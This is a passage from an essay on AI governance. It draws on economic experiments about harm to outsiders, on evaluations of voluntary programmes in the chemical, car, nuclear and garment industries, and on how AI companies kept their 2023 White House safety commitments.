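In *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets*, Plott (1983) ran eight markets with students from three colleges in the Los Angeles area. Each market had six buyers and six sellers of an imaginary good, and every trade reduced the earnings of all twelve. Their combined earnings were highest at 13 trades a round, but traders who ignored this harm would make 24.

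In the two markets without any policy, the number of trades settled at 24 to 26. At that level, a trade earned the buyer and the seller little more than a 5-cent commission each, while it cost the twelve participants about 4 cents each, or 48 cents in all. Plott found that people knew their trades affected others, but that this did not perceptibly change what they did.

He tried each of three remedies in two markets. The table shows the participants' combined earnings as a percentage of the highest possible total, averaged from the third round onwards. A negative figure means the damage was greater than the gains from trade.

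| Policy | How it worked | Earnings achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone could trade | −44.5% |
| Standard | Trading stopped after 13 trades | 34.4% |
| Tax | Sellers paid a charge on each sale equal to the damage it did at the best level | 93.3% |
| Tradable licences | Sellers needed one of 13 licences for each sale and could buy them from others | 98.3% |

The standard and the licences allowed the same number of trades, and so the same damage. Under the standard, everyone rushed for the 13 places and a lottery settled ties. High-cost sellers often got in ahead of low-cost ones. With licences, a low-cost seller could buy the right to trade from someone who had less use for it. Plott cautions that such efficiency figures probably depend on the costs and values he gave the traders, and many participants in the licence markets had taken part in similar experiments before.

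Almost everyone earned more under any of the three policies than under none. Plott worked out how participants would vote if each chose the policy that paid them most. The standard would beat the licences by six votes to five and tie with the tax, even though it wasted the most money.

The victims in these markets were the traders themselves, so the experiment is about the rivalry gap. Plott also had knowledge that no regulator of AI has. He had designed the market, so he knew the best level of trade and used it to set the tax, the standard and the number of licences.

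### Paying more to spare a stranger

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) studied a laboratory market in which production could harm people outside the market. Sellers could make a cheap product that took money from a third party, or a costlier one that reduced that harm. Among participants in Switzerland, many sellers offered the less harmful product and many buyers paid extra for it. They generally continued to do so when market conditions changed, including when sellers faced more competition or buyers had less information.

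The result is evidence against the first step of the externality argument, that a firm weighs only the harm it bears itself. If customers will pay to protect strangers, even a firm that seeks only profit has a reason to protect them. In the six-firm model, suppose customers pay a premium worth a fifth of what each unit of effort saves outsiders, or 2.8 out of 14. A firm acting alone would then make 3.8 units of effort instead of 1, and under an agreement among all six it would make 8.8 instead of 6. Both levels are clearly higher than they would be without the premium, but still less than half the socially best level of 20.

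Premiums for AI safety could easily be smaller than in the experiment. The participants knew that the cheap product took money from someone, but a company buying access to an AI model can't easily tell whether a rival model would be less useful to a gang planning to attack a hospital. The gang itself won't pay extra for a safer model.

People seem to care almost as much about harm when it is spread thinly. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful repeat of the experiment in 2019. It found that buyers and sellers were only slightly affected in their willingness to avoid harm by whether it was concentrated or spread out. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to prevent diffuse harm. Both can be true, because people who share a loss with many others are less likely to sue or organise, however much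 the seller cares about harming them.

### Groups whose projects affect outsiders

An industry agreement is a group decision, so experiments on groups resemble it more closely than experiments on markets do. Many group experiments use a *public goods game*, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common project. The project benefits the whole group, but each member gets back only part of their own contribution, so they are tempted to free ride.

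Engel and Rockenbach (2014), in *Give Everybody a Voice!*, added outsiders to this game at a German university. Each group had four members and three outsiders. All seven received 20 tokens a round, but only members could contribute to the project, each giving 0, 10 or 20 tokens. Every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member. In one version it also paid 0.2 to each outsider, in another it took 0.2 from each outsider, and in a third it did not affect them. Nine groups played each version for ten rounds.

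Members did not contribute significantly more or less when their group harmed or helped outsiders. Groups that harmed outsiders gave slightly more than groups that did not affect them, and groups that helped outsiders gave slightly less, but with nine groups in each version, these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect in either direction.

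An AI safety agreement is most like the version in which the project helps outsiders, because the firms pay for safety and the public shares the benefit. If members had cared about outsiders, they should have contributed more in this version, but they did not. *We Are Not Alone* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2009), which reports an earlier experiment by the same pair, found that both help and harm to outsiders lowered contributions when members risked ending up poorer than the outsiders.

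However, neither result measures the outsider gap. In the 2014 game, full contributions were best for the members. When the project helped outsiders, full contributions were also best for everyone, so an agreement that served only the members would have aimed for the level that was best for all. When the project harmed outsiders, they lost exactly what the members gained, so the combined payoff for all seven people was the same at every contribution level.

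Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, designed a group project that harmed outsiders more than it benefited members. In their experiment at Georgia State University, groups of four played eight rounds, and each member had 20 tokens a round. A member earned 2 cents for each token he kept. If he put a token into the project, each of the four members received 1 cent and each of two outsiders lost 3. Each contributed token therefore raised the members' combined earnings by 2 cents and cost the outsiders 6 cents in total. The members' combined earnings were highest if each contributed all 20 tokens, but the combined earnings of members and outsiders were highest if no one contributed.

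| Who the outsiders were | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|
| There were none | 47% |
| Other participants in the same room | 25% |
| People in a different room | 43% |

Contributions fell by almost half when outsiders were in the same room, but by a statistically insignificant 8% when they were in a different room. At that level of contributions, each outsider in the other room lost about $8.30 over the eight rounds so that each member could gain about $1.40.

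Distance may not be the only reason for the difference. In the same-room version, the outsiders for one group were members of another, and participants learned only at the end whether they had been outsiders themselves. They had good reason to imagine being the ones harmed. AI developers will rarely have such reason to imagine themselves in the place of a hospital patient in another country, who is more like the stranger in the other room.

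Members who could do one another favours also showed less concern for outsiders in the same room. In a second version of the game, one member at a time earned 3 cents from each token in the project instead of 1, and this position rotated. The other members contributed about as much whether or not there were outsiders, and wherever the outsiders sat. They gave more when the member in the favoured position had been generous to them before. Outsiders could not earn or return such favours. Firms that sign an agreement will deal with each other for years, and exchanging favours in the same way could make them more attentive to other signatories but not to the public.

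Conversation can have a similar effect. Delaney and Jacobson describe experiments by Schwartz-Shea and Simmons in which two players could cooperate only at the expense of a charity. Players who could talk to each other cooperated more, so the charity lost more. Players also cooperated more when they thought the charity was less deserving.

Cooperation in these experiments harms outsiders, as a price-fixing cartel does, whereas a safety agreement among AI companies would normally help outsiders. The results give more reason to worry about what else the companies might agree to once they are talking, such as resisting stricter rules.

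People showed more restraint in other studies. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues report in *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups* that people cooperate less with their own group when this hurts another one. In an experiment by Engel and Zhurakhovska, two players could cooperate at the expense of a third, and they did so less often when the harm was greater. People therefore do care about outsiders, and can care more when the loss is larger. But this concern varies a great deal between experiments, and it was weakest where the victims were out of sight.

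### Giving outsiders a vote

If the problem is that outsiders have no say, a natural remedy is to give them one. Engel and Rockenbach tried this in the second half of their 2014 experiment, where all seven participants voted on how much the members should contribute over the next ten rounds. The experimenters drew the roles again after the vote, so nobody knew when voting whether they would be a member or an outsider. The result was only a recommendation, and members could ignore it without penalty.

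| Effect of the project on outsiders | Groups that voted for full contributions | Change in average contribution after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Helped them | 6 of 9 | +0.5 tokens (not significant) |
| None | 6 of 9 | +3.1 tokens |
| Harmed them | 1 of 9 | −2.7 tokens |

The vote helped outsiders when the project harmed them. People who had been outsiders in the first half were much more likely to vote for zero, and the members cut their contributions although nobody could force them to. This is good evidence that a promise without enforcement can protect third parties, at least if they help to write it.

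When the project helped outsiders, most groups voted for full contributions and then failed to make them. Engel and Rockenbach attribute this to envy. If three members each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing, each of the three ends the round with 24, while the outsiders, who have done nothing, end with 32. When the project doesn't affect outsiders, they end with 20, less than the contributors. Members gave less after rounds in which the outsiders had earned more than the members had.

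A board of directors is much more likely to compare its company's results with those of a rival that skipped a safety measure than to resent the public for gaining more from the measure than the company does. If the rival does better, the board might cut its own company's safety effort.

In groups that left outsiders unaffected, most of the rise in contributions came from the vote itself. When Engel and Rockenbach restarted the game in nine further groups without a vote, contributions rose by only about 0.5 tokens. They decline to draw immediate policy lessons from groups of seven, but they hypothesize that joint decisions most urgently need enforcement when they leave those who carry them out worse off than others. Closing the outsider gap would leave AI firms worse off in this way.

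A vote can achieve more if it binds everyone. Blanco, Haller and Walker, in *Provision of Public Goods*, describe an experiment by Hauser and colleagues in which successive groups of players drew on the same resource. Each group could use it up or leave enough for the next. A minority of players took so much that the resource ran out, but it lasted when the players set the amount by vote. Most players were willing to hold back for successors they would never deal with, but without a common limit their restraint was wasted, as in Polborn's model of reckless competitors.

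### Letting outsiders pay

Coase's argument suggests that outsiders who cannot vote might still pay for protection. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer tested the argument in *The Coase Theorem* (1982) with groups of two or three people who bargained face to face. In the two-person version, a coin toss gave one person the right to choose among several outcomes, each paying the two people different amounts. The other could offer money for a different choice, and the experimenters enforced any deal. The bargainers usually settled on the outcome with the largest combined payoff. They often split the money equally, even when the chooser could have earned more by ignoring the other person.

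This is encouraging for cases such as a few banks negotiating with a developer over a known weakness in their software. Blanco and colleagues studied larger groups, with four members and four outsiders. Each person had 100 units of money a round, and every unit a member put into the project paid 0.4 to each of the eight. In one version, outsiders could send the members gifts. In another, they could offer to pay one unit for every unit contributed, until their fund ran out.

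The outsiders did offer money, but the members hardly responded. Contributions were lower than in groups where outsiders could pay nothing.

Part of this failure came from splitting the payment equally among all four members. A member who contributed one unit triggered a payment of one unit but received only 0.25 of it. With the 0.4 from the project, he got back 0.65, less than the 1 he would have had by keeping the unit. If he had received the whole payment, he would have got back 1.4 and gained by contributing. Outsiders who paid an AI industry body for more safety would have the same problem unless the money reached the firms that did the work.

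### From participants to companies

The sums in these experiments are small. Engel and Rockenbach's participants earned about €10 to €11 for an hour, and Delaney and Jacobson's averaged about $23 to $26. Someone who gives up a dollar or two to spare a stranger a larger loss may not give up a career or a company for the same reason.

Companies also face pressures that the experiments remove. In Delaney and Jacobson's experiment, neither the other participants nor the experimenters could tell who had made which choice. Journalists, regulators and their own staff watch AI companies, which can also be sued. This could make them more careful than an anonymous student. It is therefore hard to tell whether the experiments overstate or understate how much weight a real company gives to outsiders, and none of their percentages can serve as an estimate of it.

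A company's decisions also depend on how it is organised. Blanco and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellman and Pezanis-Christou that compared how groups made a choice affecting an outsider who had no say in it. Groups that averaged their members' proposals were more likely to take the outsider into account than those that had a hierarchy or needed everyone's consent. Most companies have a hierarchy, and an industry agreement needs the consent of every firm that signs it.

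## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Companies in other industries have made voluntary promises for decades, mostly to pollute less or prevent accidents. In 2008 the United States had more than 200 voluntary environmental programmes at the regional and national levels alone, according to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008). Researchers have measured the effects of some of these programmes and usually found them small. Most of the exceptions are programmes where accidents were expensive for the companies themselves or where someone outside the industry could punish the companies.

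### Why it is hard to measure a programme's effect

Suppose the members of a programme cut their emissions by 40% in five years. New laws, better equipment or a recession might have produced the same cut without the programme. If other companies cut their emissions by 35% over the same period, the programme probably explains only a small part of the members' progress.

Companies that join also differ from those that don't. A company that already plans to build a cleaner factory may join to get public credit for it, which makes the programme look more effective than it is. A heavy polluter may join to repair its image, then improve quickly because it has not yet made the cheapest changes, or slowly because it only wanted a better image. Chance matters too, since a plant that has a large leak one year will usually look much better the next, whatever its owner has promised.

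Researchers can correct for these differences by comparing plants of similar size that make similar products, or by comparing each company before and after it joined. They can also use an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect its emissions. For example, a trade association may require all its members to take part in a new programme. Companies that belonged to the association before the programme existed did not join the association because of it, so researchers can use their earlier membership to separate the programme's effect from the motives of companies that chose to take part.

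Evaluators also need data that companies can't easily embellish. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite evidence of bias in the greenhouse gas reductions that American companies voluntarily report. Studies of toxic pollution can avoid this problem by using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which most sizeable American factories have had to report since 1987.

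Good evaluations are still rare. Resources for the Future's *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification* reviewed research on schemes that certify products as environmentally friendly and identified 37 relevant studies. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those found benefits.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accidents hurt even careful companies.

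The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no level of emissions. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but decided for itself by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement with a scheme to use less paper in its offices. A board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

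King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, presumably because they had the most reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join.

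Members improved more slowly than non-members, although the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself, partly because membership changed little after 1990. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

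Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, a company could join, escape some of the pressure and spend less on cutting pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their instrumental variables was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme began. They estimate that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference equals about four years of typical reductions.

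The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result for accidents in the slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The slides count accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But after correcting for the kind of company that joined, the researchers estimate that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

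The size of this effect is uncertain. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard of proof, and the programme had no significant effect on fatal accidents. A second method, which matches member plants with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods still indicate that the programme made plants safer, but the pollution studies found no evidence that it reduced pollution.

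Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by arguing that members kept the part of their promise that was in their own financial interest. An accident can lead to compensation claims and higher insurance premiums, and closer attention from senior managers can prevent some accidents at little cost. Cutting pollution requires expensive equipment, and several of the pollutants were unregulated, so a company saved little by emitting less of them.

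This is some of the best evidence for the externality argument, because the same companies adopted both promises under the same programme. The comparison is imperfect because pollution was also more expensive to prevent. AI companies could divide their efforts in a similar way. A developer has good commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, but much weaker ones to stop a customer from using the model against a hospital. Under a safety framework that covers both, it could make progress on theft and very little on misuse.

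### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. According to Vidovic and Khanna, the agency wrote to chief executives and received clear commitments from about 1,300 companies, which accounted for more than 60% of the emissions in 1988. Companies had no assigned share of the reduction and could leave without penalty. The agency offered participants publicity, certificates and a chance to share information about cleaner technology.

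According to the agency, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the programme began in 1991 and measured reductions from 1988, so cuts made before anyone had committed to them also counted towards the goal. Legal requirements also contributed. Resources (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, notes that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, covered two of the chemicals and that Congress had tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

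Researchers disagree about how much of the fall the programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and found that participation led to a significant fall in toxic releases from 1991 to 1993, after correcting for companies' choice of whether to join. Participation also reduced companies' current return on investment but improved their expected long-run profits. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995 and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme.

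Part of the difficulty is that a company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) identified the individual plants that had signed up and found that they cut their releases significantly faster than other plants. The effect looked weaker in data on whole companies.

In their 2011 paper, Vidovic and Khanna also used data on plants but came to the opposite conclusion. They studied 2,034 plants whose 197 parent companies had all joined, and found that a plant's own commitment made no difference to its emissions. The two results can be reconciled because Bi and Khanna also included plants whose parent companies had never joined. Every plant in the 2011 paper shared in its parent company's good publicity, whether or not it had signed up itself. The 2011 paper therefore tests whether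 a promise works when a plant gains nothing by making it, and it can't rule out that publicity influenced whole companies.

The 33/50 programme resembles the safety commitments that the White House obtained from AI developers in 2023. Both times, the government approached leading companies, offered recognition and threatened no penalty for leaving. But the EPA asked for a reduction that anyone could check against data companies had to publish by law. Economists still can't agree whether the programme worked, and they will find it even harder to judge a promise to test models responsibly.

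### Results across many programmes

Darnall and Sides combined the results of nine studies of voluntary programmes, covering more than 30,000 companies, as Environmental Protection reports. Non-participants performed 7.7% better on average than participants, and 24% better than participants that monitored themselves. Darnall believes weak goals may be partly to blame, because some companies outside the programmes set themselves harder targets than the programmes required.

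The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) concludes that the environmental effectiveness of voluntary approaches is "often questionable" and that their economic efficiency is generally low. The second finding weakens the argument that their flexibility makes them cheaper than legislation.

The review in Resources draws on case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. The estimated effects range from nothing to a 28% reduction, with the 33/50 programme far ahead of the others. Energy and climate programmes achieved reductions of less than 10%, typically about 5%. The review describes this as an apparent outer limit for such programmes, but adds that cutting a country's energy use by 5% is not trivial and can save billions of dollars. It says voluntary programmes have a role while a law is still a long way off or lacks political support, but are hard to recommend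 where the public wants a major change in behaviour.

### The European carmakers' pledge

The case of European carmakers is the closest to a controlled comparison of voluntary and legal targets. For a decade they had a voluntary target for carbon dioxide emissions from new cars, and then the European Union imposed a legal limit on the same emissions.

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. According to DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, this was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 g. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009, and the three groups together sold about 90% of new cars in the EU. The target applied to each association as a whole, so a carmaker could free ride on its rivals' progress.

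In other respects the pledge was stronger than most AI commitments. It set an exact target and a deadline, it covered nearly the whole market, and the European Commission published the results every year. Efficient cars also save their owners fuel, so carmakers could expect some reward from customers.

Emissions fell by 11.8% between 1995 and 2003, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). But progress slowed, and ACEA's average fell only from 169.2 g in 2000 to 157.0 g in 2007. In 2008 it was 152.3 g, more than 12 g above the target. The Japanese and Korean associations started the decade with higher emissions but came much closer, reaching 142.6 g and 141.8 g in 2009. The figures for 2000 to 2009 come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

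The European carmakers' failure was clear by 2006 and led directly to binding targets, according to *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) by the campaign group Transport & Environment. The Commission announced its plan for a law in February 2007. The resulting regulation (European Union, 2009) set an average limit of 130 g for new cars, which took full effect in 2015. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, so manufacturers could no longer rely on their competitors' efforts.

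*CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in Europe* (Tietge, Dornoff and Mock, 2024) compares how quickly emissions fell under the pledge and under the law.

| Period | Situation | Average change per year, g/km |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | Voluntary pledge | −1.9 |
| 2007–2015 | The EU agrees a limit of 130 g for 2015 | −4.9 |
| 2015–2019 | Carmakers have met the limit, and the next one starts in 2020 | +0.7 |
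| 2019–2020 | A limit of 95 g begins to apply | −14 |
| 2022–2023 | Carmakers have met the limit, and the next one starts in 2025 | about −1 |

The last row uses a newer test procedure, so its emissions level is not comparable with those in earlier rows, but the slowdown is still clear.

The law required a pace only slightly faster than the pledge had. Going from 186 g in 1995 to 140 g in 2008 would have meant cutting about 3.5 g a year, and the law required cuts of 3.6 g a year to reach 130 g by 2015. Carmakers cut more slowly than they had pledged under the voluntary agreement, but much faster than the law required once it was in place.

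At about the same time, oil prices reached a record in 2008, the financial crisis made buyers more careful, some governments paid people to scrap old cars, and more than half of EU countries introduced car taxes linked to CO2 emissions. The Commission attributes part of the fall in 2009 to the economic crisis. Average emissions fell from 158.7 g in 2007 to 145.7 g in 2009, or 6.5 g a year. From 2009 to 2015 they still fell by an average of about 4.4 g a year, more than twice the rate before 2007.

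The later years are even harder to explain without the law. Emissions rose slightly after carmakers had met the 2015 limit, fell by 14 g in the year the next limit began to apply, and then levelled off again. According to the European Environment Agency, they were stable in 2024, the year before a stricter limit. Neither a recession nor a gradual improvement in technology would produce this pattern.

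The table makes the pledge look somewhat worse than it was because it leaves out the faster progress before 2000. From 186 g in 1995, ACEA's members improved by about 2.4 g a year up to 2007, which is still only half the pace under the law. All these figures also come from laboratory tests, so a carmaker could improve its result without reducing emissions on the road by the same amount.

The carmakers' record is relevant to AI because almost all the harm from CO2 falls on people other than the manufacturer and its customer, as it does when a gang uses a model to attack a hospital. It suggests that a precise target and wide coverage aren't enough if no individual company suffers for missing the target. It also shows that companies may stop improving once they have met a legal limit. The main difference is that regulators could measure a car's emissions with a standard test, whereas nobody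 has an equally reliable measure of how safe an AI model is.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear operators have a better record of self-regulation. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams to inspect its members' plants against common standards. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who considers the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

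Nuclear operators knew that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but this did not make Responsible Care's members cut their pollution faster. King and Lenox argue that a chemical association can protect its members' reputation by influencing public opinion instead of cutting pollution. A nuclear operator would find it harder to influence public opinion after a meltdown, and would also lose a very expensive plant.

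Rees identifies three other advantages. The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, government regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was what he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect the plant. In one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down, so an operator that ignored its colleagues risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

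The evidence is weaker than for the chemical industry in one respect, because every American nuclear operator belonged to the institute, leaving researchers no non-members to compare with members. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from self-regulation.

Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few, and one company's disaster could ruin the others. But AI developers compete more fiercely. An electricity company that closed a reactor for repairs did not usually lose its customers to a rival, but an AI company that delays a model may. American AI companies also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every plant and can close it. The industry body that Hassabis proposed could test models much as INPO inspects reactors, but its findings would have far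 more effect if a regulator could act on them.

### Enforceable promises after Rana Plaza

Companies can also make a voluntary agreement enforceable without a regulator by signing a contract that outsiders can help to enforce. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. A fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory had killed more than 100 a few months earlier. Western clothing retailers responded with two agreements, which Clark and Hadfield (2020) describe in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*.

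American retailers such as Gap formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which inspected factories and drew up safety standards for members to include in their supplier contracts. European retailers such as H&M went further with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Its members also committed to funding safety programmes, and an independent arbitrator could enforce their obligations. Trade unions had seats on its governing board, and a representative of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, chaired it.

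No law obliged retailers to sign the Accord, but once they had signed, they could not simply change their minds. This made the Accord closer to the binding agreements in Han and colleagues' model than to an AI company's safety framework. It also gave the people in danger a say, whereas the externality argument implies that such agreements will leave them out.

The Accord shows that competing companies will sometimes accept outside enforcement, at least after a disaster that shocks their customers. But comparing the two agreements' terms does not establish that the Accord made factories safer than the Alliance did. European and American retailers may have bought from different factories, or faced different pressure from customers and unions at home, so a fair test would have to deal with the same selection problem as the studies of chemical plants.

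AI companies could copy some of its terms. They could sign a contract that lets an arbitrator order them to carry out promised tests, and give consumer groups or hospitals seats on the board that oversees the contract. But garment workers, unlike the future victims of an AI system, were an identifiable group already represented by unions. The retailers also promised to repair buildings, and engineers have well-established standards for that work.

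### What the better programmes have in common

*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) combines 103 studies of 23 programmes to find out why some work better than others. It concludes that participants improve their environmental performance more when a programme has better governance, meaning more rigorous internal rules and procedures, and that better governance also improves their financial results.

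In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, lists three features of effective programmes. They use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, assess compliance clearly and impartially, and have a way to revise their rules. The nuclear institute was backed by a regulator and inspected its members, while Responsible Care in its early years relied on members' self-reports.

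However, independent checks do not always help. Responsible Care began requiring certification by outside auditors in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 chemical plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data from 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

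Certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their effect on the environment, has a better record. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that plants adopting the standard were already cleaner than others and improved further afterwards. Both ISO 14001 and Responsible Care mainly prescribe management procedures, so the lack of emissions limits can't fully explain why only one seemed to work. The difference may come from who joined, since Responsible Care attracted companies with above-average pollution.

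These results are a reason to welcome independent evaluators of AI companies, such as those Amodei has promised to admit to Anthropic, but not to expect too much from them. If a company's own framework allows a dangerous release, an evaluator may do no more than confirm that the company followed it.

Rewards and penalties seem to increase participation more than they increase what each participant does. Denmark rebated almost 100% of its carbon tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement to use energy more efficiently, and companies that broke the agreement had to repay the rebate. Resources reports estimated savings of 2% to 8%, but calls the higher figure doubtful because it comes from a small number of companies. Across the energy programmes in its review, stronger incentives led each participant to improve only slightly more but persuaded many more companies to take part,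 so the total effect was larger. In the race to develop AI, where a single reckless company can endanger everyone, wider participation could matter a great deal even if each company did only a little more.

The level of the target matters as well. In 2001 the British government made climate agreements with 48 industry associations, covering about 12,000 sites and almost 44% of the country's industrial emissions. Companies that did better than their target could sell emission rights to those that did worse. In the first two years, total emissions were well below the targets, but emission rights were cheap and few companies traded them. According to Resources, this suggests that the targets were easy to meet and that the agreements achieved only modest reductions beyond what would have happened anyway. An AI company that meets every commitment in its safety framework may likewise have promised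 little more than it already intended to do.

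## What AI companies promised and what they did

Most of the evidence is about whether AI companies kept their promises, because that is easier to check than whether the promises were worth making. The best evidence covers the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023.

### Scores for the 2023 commitments

Seven companies signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They all promised the same eight things. They would share information about risks, protect their unreleased model weights, and have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The companies also promised to reward people who reported flaws, label AI-generated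 content, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. For instance, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it lets only the relevant staff access its model weights.

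The average company scored 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, took the top six places. For two of the eight commitments, no company earned full marks.

The researchers gave companies a zero wherever they found too little public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it, so the average of 54% doesn't mean that companies broke almost half of their promises.

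Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%. It would be surprising if companies had neglected this promise more than any other, because developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their most valuable asset from theft. They may have scored poorly because they don't want to describe their defences to thieves. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own, which is one reason Wang and colleagues recommend different commitments for different kinds of company.

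The scores may overstate what the companies did. Because the question about advancing safety research is yes-or-no, a company that publishes a few papers a year could get the same mark as one that devotes a tenth of its staff to the subject. The scores also have no baseline. Companies might have tested their models and paid for reports of flaws without any commitment, just as the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care might have cut their pollution anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after signing, companies should report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether signing changed anything.

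The wording of the commitments also left gaps that compliance scores don't measure. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release a model without running the promised tests and still comply, even if criminals could use the model to hack hospitals. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced existing model. This covered developers that were catching up, but it still exempted a new model that was no more powerful than the same company's previous best.

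The companies intended their voluntary commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's binding executive order on AI on his first day in office, as Mondaq reports, but the companies' commitments stayed in place.

### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. They included some of the companies that had signed the White House commitments, as well as xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that set out the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

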